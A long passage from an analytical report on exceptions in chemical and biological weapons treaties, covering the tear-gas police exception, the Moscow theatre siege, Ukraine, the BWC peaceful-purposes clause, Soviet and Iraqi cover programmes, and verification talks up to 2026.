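Tear gas may not explain the difference. Bad weather often kept aircraft away from Hue, and commanders at first restricted heavy artillery to spare the city. The figure of 944 deaths comes from the South Vietnamese government, an American ally, which attributed most civilian casualties to other causes. Estimates of all civilian deaths in Hue range from 4,000 to 7,000. If the fighting had killed 2,240 of these people, Hue's death rate would equal the lower figure for Fallujah.

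Mannina also describes a battalion that took sixteen blocks of Hue in two weeks, with casualties of nearly 50 per cent, and then used tear gas to clear the last twelve blocks in two days without losing anyone. But commanders declared the city secure on the first morning of those two days, so there may have been few defenders left.

Mannina does not claim to have proved the case and asks the military to test it with simulations. A CS grenade is plausibly less dangerous to a family in a cellar than a tank shell, although Verwey's calculation suggests that the grenade could kill them too. Mannina then goes further and suggests that mortar shells filled with fentanyl, a powerful opioid, might suit fighting in cities. Schelling's argument predicts this kind of step. If tear gas is acceptable because it kills fewer people than a bomb, the same reasoning supports stronger gases.

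### The Moscow theatre siege and the 2021 decision

By then Russia had already used a fentanyl derivative. In October 2002, after Chechen militants took 979 people hostage in a Moscow theatre, Russian forces filled the building with the drug and stormed it. Mannina reports that 851 hostages were freed and 128 died, while Ballard puts the death toll at more than 117.

Russia could say that this was law enforcement, and Ballard thought Russia seemed to be within its rights. The British Medical Association reported in 2007 that several NATO countries were also interested in using drugs as weapons. The police exception was becoming more dangerous to the ban than it had ever been with tear gas, because a government could develop potent new agents, and ways to spread them, and call it police work.

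Ballard wanted an amendment listing the agents that police may use, but a single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia could have blocked one. In December 2021 the members instead decided by majority vote, with Russia opposed, that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement under the convention. The decision came nineteen years after Russian forces stormed the theatre, and the governments that voted against it may not consider themselves bound. But on most members' reading, the exception is now narrower than it was then.

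### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, confirmed in 2024 that the tear gas CS had been used in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), but finding the gas does not show who released it. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation blamed Russian troops for an attack in 2024. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Україна передала країнам-учасницям Конвенції результати розслідування застосування рф хімічних боєприпасів* (2026).

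That total comes from one side in the war. The investigation of the single attack has better support, because the OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russia's envoy replied that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The envoy also accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself (RIA Novosti, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*, 2026). Thirty-four countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*, 2026).

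If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, the rule against tear gas in war has failed badly there. The police exception may have contributed to this, since it keeps CS grenades in lawful production. Yet in these exchanges Russia disputed the evidence and did not defend tear gas as a lawful weapon, so acceptance of the rule has held up better than compliance with it.

### Has the exception damaged the ban on lethal gas?

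The tear gas exception probably hasn't weakened the ban much, since the best-known lethal attacks of recent years had little to do with tear gas or policing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* focuses on Syria's attacks during its civil war, North Korea's murder of Kim Jong-nam with VX in 2017 and Russia's use of the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018. All three governments denied responsibility, and none claimed to be enforcing the law. The institute thinks the ban is eroding fast and blames uneven enforcement. Price (2013) was more hopeful about Syria, arguing that the denials and the outcry had reinforced the taboo, but Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons afterwards.

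The exception also helped the convention attract members. Most of its members hold tear gas for their police, and many would probably have stayed out of a treaty that made them give it up. Those members then accepted inspections and destroyed nearly all the chemical weapons they had declared. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, attributes the ban's strength to this monitoring and near-universal condemnation as well as the legal text.

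The war in Ukraine could still change this judgement. In May 2024 the American State Department accused Russia of also using chloropicrin there, a choking agent from the First World War. Ballard's list of widely accepted tear gases includes chloropicrin, but the convention lists it as a controlled chemical, so it cannot lawfully count as a riot-control agent. If the accusation is right, Russian troops have already gone beyond riot-control agents, and Longuet's warning about escalation applies to a member of the convention.

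## The peaceful-purposes clause in the Biological Weapons Convention

The tear gas exception covers only police use of a few mild chemicals. The equivalent clause in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is far broader, because it lets a member keep any germ or toxin, including the most lethal, for peaceful purposes.

### Article I, phrase by phrase

Members undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. Tuzmukhamedov takes the opening words to mean that a member may not make biological weapons even if an enemy has them. Governments had treated gas more leniently. A draft for the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 made the ban on gas "subject to reciprocity" but the ban on germs unconditional.

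Paragraph 1 of Article I covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". This wording includes toxins that chemists make without any living organism. The ban applies only to types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", a test specialists call the general purpose criterion. Prophylactic work prevents disease, as a vaccine does, and protective work includes masks and air filters. The convention does not define the "other peaceful purposes".

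Paragraph 2 of Article I bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It has no peaceful-purposes clause, so a member that may lawfully keep anthrax still may not keep a bomb designed to spread it. Because the ban is limited to equipment "designed" for such uses, it does not cover ordinary equipment that could be misused, such as a crop sprayer.

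This ban on weapons is close to the kind of simple rule that Schelling preferred, though a defence laboratory could still argue that its work falls outside it. The laboratory might build a germ bomb to test its alarms and masks, and say that it did not design the bomb "for hostile purposes". It might add that "such agents" means only the agents that paragraph 1 forbids, so the ban does not cover a device for lawfully held germs. However, a weapon's design is the same whatever its owner plans to do with it, and if the drafters had wanted a protective exception for weapons, they could have repeated the one they had just written for germs. The stricter reading fits the text better, but the question became practical when the CIA commissioned a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet as defensive research.

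### One laboratory and one pathogen

Suppose a veterinary institute keeps a few vials of a bacterium that kills cattle and sometimes people. Its staff are developing a cattle vaccine. Each row of the table changes the facts a little.

| Facts | What matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A few vials, for a vaccine against a disease that local herds catch | Type, quantity and purpose all fit | Lawful |
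| The disease has never occurred in the region | Type | Lawful only with another reason, such as preparing to diagnose an outbreak |
| The institute grows a hundred times what its vaccine work needs | Quantity | Unlawful |
| The government decides to vaccinate every herd in the country, which needs that much | Quantity, in the light of a new purpose | Lawful again |
| The institute has only a few vials, but the army has told it to prepare a weapon | Purpose | Unlawful |
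| The institute builds a device designed to spread the bacterium among enemy troops | Paragraph 2 | Unlawful, even if it has destroyed the vials |

An inspector could identify the bacterium and measure the stock, but the army's instructions might exist only in a locked file or in somebody's memory. The army could even argue that a few vials are a quantity that vaccine work would justify, since paragraph 1 refers to types and quantities and does not mention the holder's intentions. This defence would be weak if nobody at the institute was still working on a vaccine.

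The treaty gives no figures for permitted quantities, so the size of a stock is of limited help in judging whether its purpose is peaceful. Leitenberg reports in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that in 2002 the American Defense Department said it set no numerical limits on the agents it held, though the amounts were "generally small". One specialist he cites thought that 50 or 100 pounds of an agent would certainly point to a weapons programme, which leaves much room for argument about smaller stocks.

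### Why not list the forbidden germs?

A list of banned germs would have been easier to enforce, since an inspector would only have to identify which germs a lab held. But it would have stopped medical research on those germs unless it included an exception, and it would not have covered organisms that nobody had yet discovered or made.

Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the purpose test has kept the BWC up to date. Gene-edited and AI-designed pathogens are still biological agents, so the ban already covers them when somebody makes them for a hostile purpose. A list of banned agents drawn up in 1972 could not have included viruses that did not yet exist. In August 2026, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian diplomat who chairs the members' current talks on strengthening the treaty, mentioned reports that AI had designed viruses never before seen in nature.

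Bijl and colleagues also describe two drawbacks. Intent is very hard to prove, and governments can disagree about what the words cover. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping an insect crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands then said that the BWC did not cover insects. To avoid having to prove intent, Bijl and colleagues propose grading laboratories on warning signs such as unexplained stocks, hidden protocols and missing safety plans. A laboratory could get a bad grade through carelessness alone, which they regard as an advantage because it makes a bad grade less of an accusation. They admit that this also blurs the line between an accident and a violation.

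A treaty can use a list for reporting and a purpose test for the ban itself. Negotiators tried this in the 1990s, when the Ad Hoc Group was drafting a protocol to add verification to the BWC. The group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) includes draft lists of agents that would help determine what members had to declare. Holding an agent for use as a weapon would still have been illegal even if it wasn't on the lists.

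The purpose test also made the BWC easier to accept. A treaty that banned all work on anthrax or plague would have required countries to give up vaccines and diagnosis along with weapons. The test probably helped the treaty pass the General Assembly unopposed, but it is unclear how much, because the United States had already decided to destroy its biological weapons and the treaty included no inspections that countries might have opposed. The chemical weapons ban also has a general purpose criterion, yet governments did not agree on that treaty until 1993.

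### The research ban that disappeared

Britain had wanted a stricter treaty. In August 1968 it proposed a ban on research aimed at producing biological weapons, and suggested giving civilian health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion. Its draft convention of 10 July 1969 kept the research ban, which would have committed members "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of forbidden agents or equipment.

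The same draft already allowed peaceful uses. It banned agents with "no independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes". The final text dropped the word "independent" and added "protective", which made the exception cover military defence programmes more clearly.

Negotiations stalled for some time over whether to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. In March 1971 the Soviet Union submitted a draft on biological weapons alone, and on 5 August the American and Soviet delegations presented identical texts, which did not mention research. Britain declined to sponsor the joint draft and joined Canada in proposing changes, according to press headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. By November a British minister, Godber, was telling Parliament that the treaty covered "much the same ground" as the British draft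 (Hansard (1971)). He had been asked whether Britain would try to restore another lost provision, under which the UN Secretary-General would automatically investigate any complaint that a country had used biological weapons.

Leitenberg says that the American and Soviet drafters left out the research ban, but gives no reason. American negotiators may have wanted to avoid a clause that would invite arguments about their own country's research. President Nixon's directive of November 1969 confined the American biological programme to defence, but added that this "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. A study behind the decision had concluded that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. The Soviet Union had a worse motive for omitting the ban. Leonard, the lead American negotiator, writes in *An Essential First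 Step* that Moscow was vastly enlarging a secret weapons programme during the talks.

Neither motive is proof. The British wording forbade only research "aimed at production", so it would not necessarily have stopped the Americans from studying an attacker's methods. The ban would have been another purpose test, applied to work that is harder to see than a stockpile. In 1970 Leitenberg studied whether anyone could tell offensive research from defensive research. He concluded that it depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme, which he later admitted was circular.

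As adopted, the ban covers activities from "develop" onward, but governments have never agreed where research ends and development begins. It is also unclear how much testing or production a defensive programme may do before it becomes a weapons programme. One suggestion, which Leitenberg finds plausible, is to draw the line where someone combines an agent with a munition or a spraying device, even if the test uses a harmless substitute. This would at least give outsiders a physical object to look for.

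The scholar Nicholas Sims revived the British idea thirty years later. The University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024) recounts his proposal that members use their Fifth Review Conference, which opened in 2001, to recognise an obligation in the words of the old British drafts. The members' 1996 declaration on the use of biological weapons was a precedent for widening the treaty without amending it. But the conference ended without a final declaration.

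### Definitions that never took effect

By August 1999 the Ad Hoc Group had draft definitions of the permitted purposes. They were still in square brackets, which diplomats put around text that they have not agreed:

- Prophylactic purposes: identifying, preventing and treating diseases caused by biological agents and toxins.
- Protective purposes: those "directly linked with protection from biological weapons".
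- Other peaceful purposes: industrial, agricultural, veterinary, research, medical and pharmaceutical work.

These definitions would not have settled much. A government that built a germ bomb to test its masks would have called the work "directly linked" with protection, and its critics would have disagreed. The third definition might have made matters worse, because it listed "research" among the peaceful purposes without qualification, although Britain had once wanted to forbid some research.

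One draft defined "hostile purposes" more narrowly than the ordinary meaning, as a state's use of biological weapons against people, animals or plants in another state with which it was not at war. The treaty's separate phrase "in armed conflict" would still have covered wars, but the ban might not have covered a government that used germs on its own rioting citizens. Tuzmukhamedov thinks the existing wording covers internal unrest as well.

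Russia pressed hardest for definitions. Ward (2004) suspected that it wanted legal "safe harbors" for an ongoing weapons programme, since a country that knows exactly what the rules allow can describe its work in those terms. Some delegations also objected that defining the words of Article I would in effect amend the treaty. Others replied that inspectors could not verify a ban with undefined terms. That is a serious argument, but these definitions would have given inspectors little help. The talks collapsed in 2001 without adopting them.

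Pearson (2004), in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*, warned of "real dangers for peace and security" if governments failed to maintain the general purpose criterion. Governments have not changed its wording so far. In August 2026, while deciding what future talks on verification should cover, delegates resolved a disagreement by following the structure of Article I. The compromise lists prohibited activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery, according to a United Nations transcript.

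### Article X and the claim to technology

Article I permits peaceful work but does not require other countries to support it. Article X goes further by giving members a right to take part in exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. That right suggests that someone ought to supply these things. Article X also requires members to avoid applying the treaty in ways that needlessly hold back peaceful uses.

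The peaceful-purposes clause caused little trouble at first. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), it entered the negotiations in a Soviet-bloc draft of 1971, with wording that largely followed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-aligned countries added, with little opposition, a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biology. This gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons something to gain by joining.

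As developing countries gained influence among the members, they began to treat Article X as a promise of help with their development. Exporters pointed to Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. When a laboratory orders a fermenter, the vessel in which microbes grow, Article X favours the sale if the fermenter is for vaccines, but Article III forbids it if the fermenter is for a weapon. The exporter has to judge the buyer's purpose in advance, usually without being able to inspect the laboratory.

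In the 1990s some members wanted to abolish all restrictions on trade between members, and some wanted a body that could rule on refused exports. These members complained especially about the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela still argue that American sanctions violate Article X by keeping out medical supplies. The governments they accuse reply that they do not block legitimate trade and already provide considerable help.

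The Soviet Union and Iraq both built biological weapons after signing the BWC, which supports the exporters' argument that a signature is poor evidence of a buyer's purpose. The importers' best point is that exporting governments judge disputes in which they have an interest. Since 1988, the United States has publicly accused Iran of running a biological weapons programme, but Leitenberg complained that Washington had never disclosed its evidence for such charges. Without that evidence, a country refused equipment on these grounds has nothing specific to rebut.

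An inspectorate would give exporters better grounds for trusting buyers and give honest buyers a way to dispel suspicion. Yet disputes over Article X and export controls were among the fiercest in the verification talks of the 1990s, and may have slowed progress on everything else. The peaceful-purposes exception has probably harmed the BWC more through these disputes than by letting countries keep germs for vaccines.

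### The dispute in August 2026

BWC members disagreed over the same issue again when a working group met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. The group has been negotiating measures to strengthen the treaty since 2023, including a body to promote cooperation under Article X and another to review new science. It decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block the result.

Importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries wanted to keep the final decision. Richard Guthrie, who followed the session for CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), thought that this and the related dispute over sanctions were probably the hardest agenda items. India and Norway led private talks on sanctions and reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". Delegates also could not agree whether the text should say "peaceful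 uses" or "purposes not prohibited under the Convention".

On the last day they agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions, after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. They accepted one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open. Transfer controls were still "deeply contested", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

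By then delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the group's report, either formally or in informal talks. But all of it is provisional until they accept the whole document, and their last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

CBW Events also reported that some delegates were privately wondering whether to pursue biological arms control elsewhere. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an obvious candidate. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could hold up work on investigations by demanding progress on trade. However, it bans only the use of biological weapons in war, not making or keeping them.

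## Secret weapons programmes run as civilian or defensive work

The Soviet Union was already breaking the BWC when the treaty took effect. Its biological weapons programme was the largest and most sophisticated any country has run, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Much of the programme operated inside an organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products, which the treaty allows.

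### Biopreparat

Soviet military research on germs began in 1928. By the late 1960s the country had a large nuclear arsenal and its generals were losing interest in germs, until Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with friends in the Kremlin, argued that modern biotechnology could produce better weapons. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the modern programme to a secret decree of 1971, the year before the BWC opened for signature. Another decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, officially a civilian industrial association.

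Biopreparat had just under 40 sites and reported to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but a directorate of the defence ministry funded and supervised it and supplied most of its staff. Many of its plants sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. About 65,000 people worked on the whole weapons programme, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat and the others mainly for the armed forces and the agriculture ministry.

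Some plants were reserves for wartime, and the authorities tested them from time to time to make sure they could start producing weapons at short notice. A purpose test is hard to apply to such a plant because it may contain no weapons or suspicious stocks of germs until the order to start production comes.

Biopreparat also deceived its own recruits. Most scientists joined to study how microbes cause disease, and thought it odd that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory. Officials later told the best of them that the work had a military use, but only to defend the country against an aggressive American weapons programme. One scientist vomited within minutes of being told. Scientists with a third level of clearance learned that the work was offensive, and those with a fourth learned about particular weapons.

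The first two stories match purposes that the BWC permits. A new recruit thought the work was peaceful research, and a scientist one level up thought it was protective.

### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk after staff failed to replace an air filter, and it killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth within a year, but they had little solid evidence about the wider weapons programme. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said their estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". Satellite photographs helped little because the main buildings at Stepnogorsk, one of the biggest plants, looked unremarkable from outside.

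The breakthrough in exposing the Soviet programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American officials had assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not pursue biological ones. When they questioned the Soviet leadership, it invited them to visit selected sites. Before the visits, staff hid equipment and memorised cover stories, and Mikhail Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume once the visitors had gone.

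Western experts visited seven sites between 1991 and 1994. They noticed safety equipment far beyond what the supposed research required, and concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the work on plague. The experts could not prove the purpose of everything they saw, but the visits made the official story very hard to believe.

In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected later that year and described the programme in much more detail. Smithson thinks Britain and the United States never applied enough pressure to make Russia shut the programme down completely. Russia has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, and outsiders have never entered its core military laboratories.

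### Iraq's borrowed cover

Iraq's biological weapons programme employed about 500 people. It had no equivalent of Biopreparat, so it used the names and equipment of ordinary civilian bodies. In 1988 the health ministry bought 40 tons of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, from a British company, and the weapons team received it. In 1990 the programme took over part of a plant that made foot-and-mouth vaccine.

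After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a team of inspectors, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Saddam Hussein approved a new cover story for Al Hakam, the main biological weapons factory, under which it would make pesticide from bacteria and protein from microbes. The factory did produce about 40 tons of pesticide a year. Farmers disliked the pesticide because they had to sprinkle it on each plant by hand, but making it gave the staff a reason to keep their equipment and skills.

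Some inspectors realised on their first visit that the Iraqis were lying. They found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam the following year. The BWC's reference to quantities was useful here because the inspectors could show, without having to prove intent, that the amounts did not fit the stated purpose.

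The UN inspectors in Iraq (UNSCOM) needed four years to get the country to admit that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, even though they had powers that no treaty body is likely to get. Iraq was under sanctions after losing the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States lent the inspectors a U-2 spy plane.

### Telling a weapons plant from a vaccine plant

Before the 1991 war, analysts looked for Iraqi weapons sites partly by their fences, guard towers and air-handling systems. Coalition aircraft destroyed an infant milk factory that had no part in the programme. They did not bomb Al Hakam, a germ weapons plant in the desert, because nobody had recognised what it was, despite its heavy security. They also spared the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, which had little visible security.

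In 1993 the American Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center compiled a more systematic list of about forty characteristics, which Leitenberg reproduces in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The list contrasts a weapons site with a legitimate one under five headings: funding and personnel, buildings and security, technical features, safety, and the flow of materials. That year, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service also published a list of twelve signs that a country has a weapons programme. Many items on both lists also fit lawful sites.

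| Suspicious sign | List | Lawful site with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Military funding and staff | American | An army institute that tests vaccines |
| Air pressure and filters that keep germs inside | American | A civilian laboratory that studies deadly viruses |
| Fermenters larger than 500 litres | American | An antibiotics factory |
| Fermenters larger than 50 litres | Russian | A small brewery |
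| Work on dangerous germs that do not occur locally | Russian | The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| More vaccine than peacetime requires | Russian | A national reserve against epidemics |

Leitenberg thinks the American list as a whole separates the two kinds of site reasonably well, but that a single sign may mean nothing. He calls the Russian list "superindicative" because it describes the most that a very large programme might contain. It would have fitted the Soviet programme perfectly, and even includes an unusual outbreak of disease like the one in Sverdlovsk.

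Inspectors using the American list could also have cleared weapons sites. Commercial products count on the list as a sign of legitimate work, but many Biopreparat plants had them. Elaborate safety equipment counts as suspicious, but Iraq had produced germs in buildings without proper containment, which astonished UNSCOM's inspectors.

Since weapons sites are rare, even a good list of warning signs will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 biological sites make weapons. A list that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, produces about 509 suspects, of which 500 are innocent. A second, equally accurate test would leave about eight weapons sites and 25 innocent ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice they are related. An army laboratory that tests vaccines is likely to have guards, special filters, test animals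 and military pay all at once, so counting each as separate evidence would exaggerate the case against it.

What is found inside a laboratory can also wrongly suggest weapons work. In 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German armed forces of offensive research because one of their laboratories had bacteria with added genes for antibiotic resistance. The bacteria had come from a Swedish laboratory with the genes already added as markers, a routine research technique.

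A short visit may not settle an accusation either. In 2002 the American official John Bolton said Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open. An American research group toured nine sites in three days, but saw only five of the eleven institutes Cuba had listed as relevant. Two years later Bolton repeated the charge but admitted that the intelligence was "problematic".

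False alarms can do serious harm. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, including mobile laboratories, and this claim became part of the public case for the 2003 invasion. The claim about the laboratories depended on a single defector. Investigators found no active programme after the war.

### Did the exception cause the violations?

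The peaceful-purposes clause helped the Soviet Union and Iraq conceal their weapons programmes by letting them claim that fermenters, animal houses and imported bacteria were for vaccines or pesticides. It also gave the Soviet authorities a respectable explanation to offer scientists who might have objected to making weapons. A breach was harder to prove because the activity itself was permitted, as with civilian enrichment under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

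But the clause cannot explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. The programme was more than forty years old when the treaty opened for signature, and the decree that expanded it also came before the treaty. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, described germ weapons as a surprise advantage that cost very little compared with other arms. The work also plainly violated Article I, and the Soviet Union hid it in unmapped closed cities rather than defend it as a permitted use. When anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed bad meat and did not claim that the work was vaccine research.

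Iraq is a weaker test of the treaty because it signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a full member for most of the programme's life. It still used civilian cover, which suggests that a government will disguise weapons work as vaccine production whether or not a treaty gives it a legal reason to.

A narrower exception might have made some difference. If the BWC had allowed civilian work but forbidden military defence research, Soviet officials could not have claimed that the work described in the second-level story was lawful. They could still have used the civilian story, since no government was going to close its vaccine factories. The exception probably made the Soviet violation easier to run and harder to prove, but did not cause it.

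The exception for defensive work may also have done harm by making honest compliance look like cheating. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that Soviet officials did not believe President Nixon when he renounced biological weapons in 1969, and assumed that the Americans were only hiding their programme better. The United States did openly keep a defensive programme, which could have looked from Moscow like the old one under a new name.

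According to FAS, American deception may have strengthened this belief. In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American germ weapons programme, a campaign that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". The available Politburo papers do not mention the campaign, so its effect on the leadership is unclear. Some officials also had little interest in learning the truth. After a Soviet team returned from a tour of American sites that began in December 1991, military leaders asked Alibek and others for reports that would justify keeping the Soviet programme.

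### A purpose test with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a purpose test, so it helps separate the effect of the exception from the effect of missing verification. Its members accepted inspections and destroyed nearly all their declared stocks, which shows that a purpose test can coexist with serious verification. No comparable process exists for biological weapons, and nobody has confirmed that Russia dismantled everything it inherited.

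The prospect of chemical inspections seems to have influenced even the Soviet germ programme. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying its biological stockpiles and the lines that filled the weapons, because it expected a chemical treaty to bring foreign visitors. That was more than the BWC had achieved by itself in eleven years, but the defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated delays, and advanced research continued.

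The comparison has limits. Chemical weapons programmes need large amounts of material, which inspectors can count and weigh, whereas a vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. A clean inspection of a biological site would therefore be less reassuring. Governments also agreed on the chemical treaty after the Cold War, when Moscow was much readier to accept inspections than it had been in 1972. And Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, so inspections do not guarantee compliance. The lack of verification still seems to explain how long the Soviet programme lasted better than the exception does, though the weak response after 1989 suggests that finding a violation is only part of the problem.

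### Annual declarations

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to send each other yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. Each government is supposed to report its high-containment laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons programme. These declarations could make the peaceful-purposes exception safer, because an undeclared plant would look suspicious if someone discovered it.

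However, nobody checks the declarations, and many members have not sent them every year. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union declared only defensive work. Russia acknowledged the old programme in its 1992 declaration but maintained that it had never achieved anything of military significance. American officials complain that Russia has reported "nothing new to declare" every year since. Governments can use the forms to repeat a cover story as well as to give honest reassurance.

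### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Ad Hoc Group's draft protocol on verification would have required members to declare certain sites, allowed visits to them and set up investigations of suspected violations. Between 1993 and 2000, fifteen countries, including Canada and Iran, reported on trial inspections held to test what inspectors could learn at real laboratories and factories.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and drug-company secrets at risk. That December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference in disarray.

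The first American objection had some merit, because a government with a secret plant would leave it off the declaration. But the protocol also provided for investigations, and the visits to Russia and Iraq had shown that experts on site can notice when an explanation does not match what they see. The objection about secrets follows directly from the exception, since most of the sites that inspectors visited would have been lawful, and honest companies and laboratories would have borne most of the burden. The United States also had secret defence projects that it had not declared.

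The exception therefore explains some of the lack of inspectors, but not most of it. The chemical industry also has trade secrets, and governments found ways to protect them while letting inspectors in.

### Verification talks before the 2027 review conference

Members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022, when they created the present working group. Its mandate allows it to consider legally binding measures (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group failed to finish its final report in December 2025, so its chair called an extra session for February 2026 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

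By August 2026 the group had settled its text on confidence-building measures and almost all of its text on verification. The verification text would set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might cover, but would not create inspectors. Delegates were still arguing over whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States had raised questions about this. India wanted any system to treat all members equally. CBW Events identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the overall direction of the draft, which most others broadly supported.

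The United States has separately proposed an AI system to monitor compliance with the BWC. It might help analysts spot unusual purchases or notice when a scientist suddenly stops publishing, but it would face the same difficulty of finding a few violators among thousands of legitimate sites. Smithson argues that the treaty would still need inspections to provide concrete evidence.

All members will meet in the week after the working group's last session and set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Meyer, the group's chair, wants that conference to put the decisions into effect at once. If it only starts another process, members may have to wait until the next review conference, in 2032, to act on the results.

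## How far defensive research on biological weapons may go

BWC members have never amended Article I, but a government can allow itself more research by reading "protective" purposes more broadly. The United States is the most visible case because it is more open about its biodefence than many other countries. In 1975 its official list of permitted work mostly covered items such as masks and air filters. By 2000 a CIA contractor had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet.

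### The American reading from 1969 to 2001

Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, issued the first set of limits in November 1969 to carry out President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. His memorandum allowed some offensive research for defensive purposes but did not specify what kinds. The Pentagon later made the policy sound stricter than it was, claiming in a January 2002 press statement that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969" (quoted in Leitenberg, *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*).

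In December 1975, nine months after the BWC took effect, Kissinger's successor Brent Scowcroft gave agencies a list of what the treaty permitted, including protective clothing, air and water filters, detectors, decontamination equipment and "vulnerability studies". Tucker notes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the list did not authorise creating new germs or new ways of turning germs into weapons. "Vulnerability studies" was the loosest item, because an agency could argue that building a weapon was the surest way to measure vulnerability to it.

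For about twenty years the army's biodefence programme was fairly open. Its threat studies were unclassified, and Congress received detailed annual reports on them. The lawyer Richard Falk complained in 1984 that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, which encouraged abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, a Defense Department official, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write.

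In May 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, told a Senate committee that the BWC prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. He also called it "absurd" to make new germs merely to test treatments on them.

But this was one officer's testimony, and it did not bind later officials. In the late 1990s, as fear of terrorism grew, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret threat assessments. Such assessments examine what an attacker could do and sometimes involve making or testing parts of a weapon. Tucker thinks the new assessments clearly exceeded Scowcroft's limits. Nobody told Congress about the change, and the White House's national security staff did not fully know about some of the work.

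The American interpretation became stricter before it loosened. The 1969 memorandum was vaguer than the one that followed it, and Huxsoll's version was the strictest. The agencies abandoned that strictness within about ten years, without a new treaty or any public announcement.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

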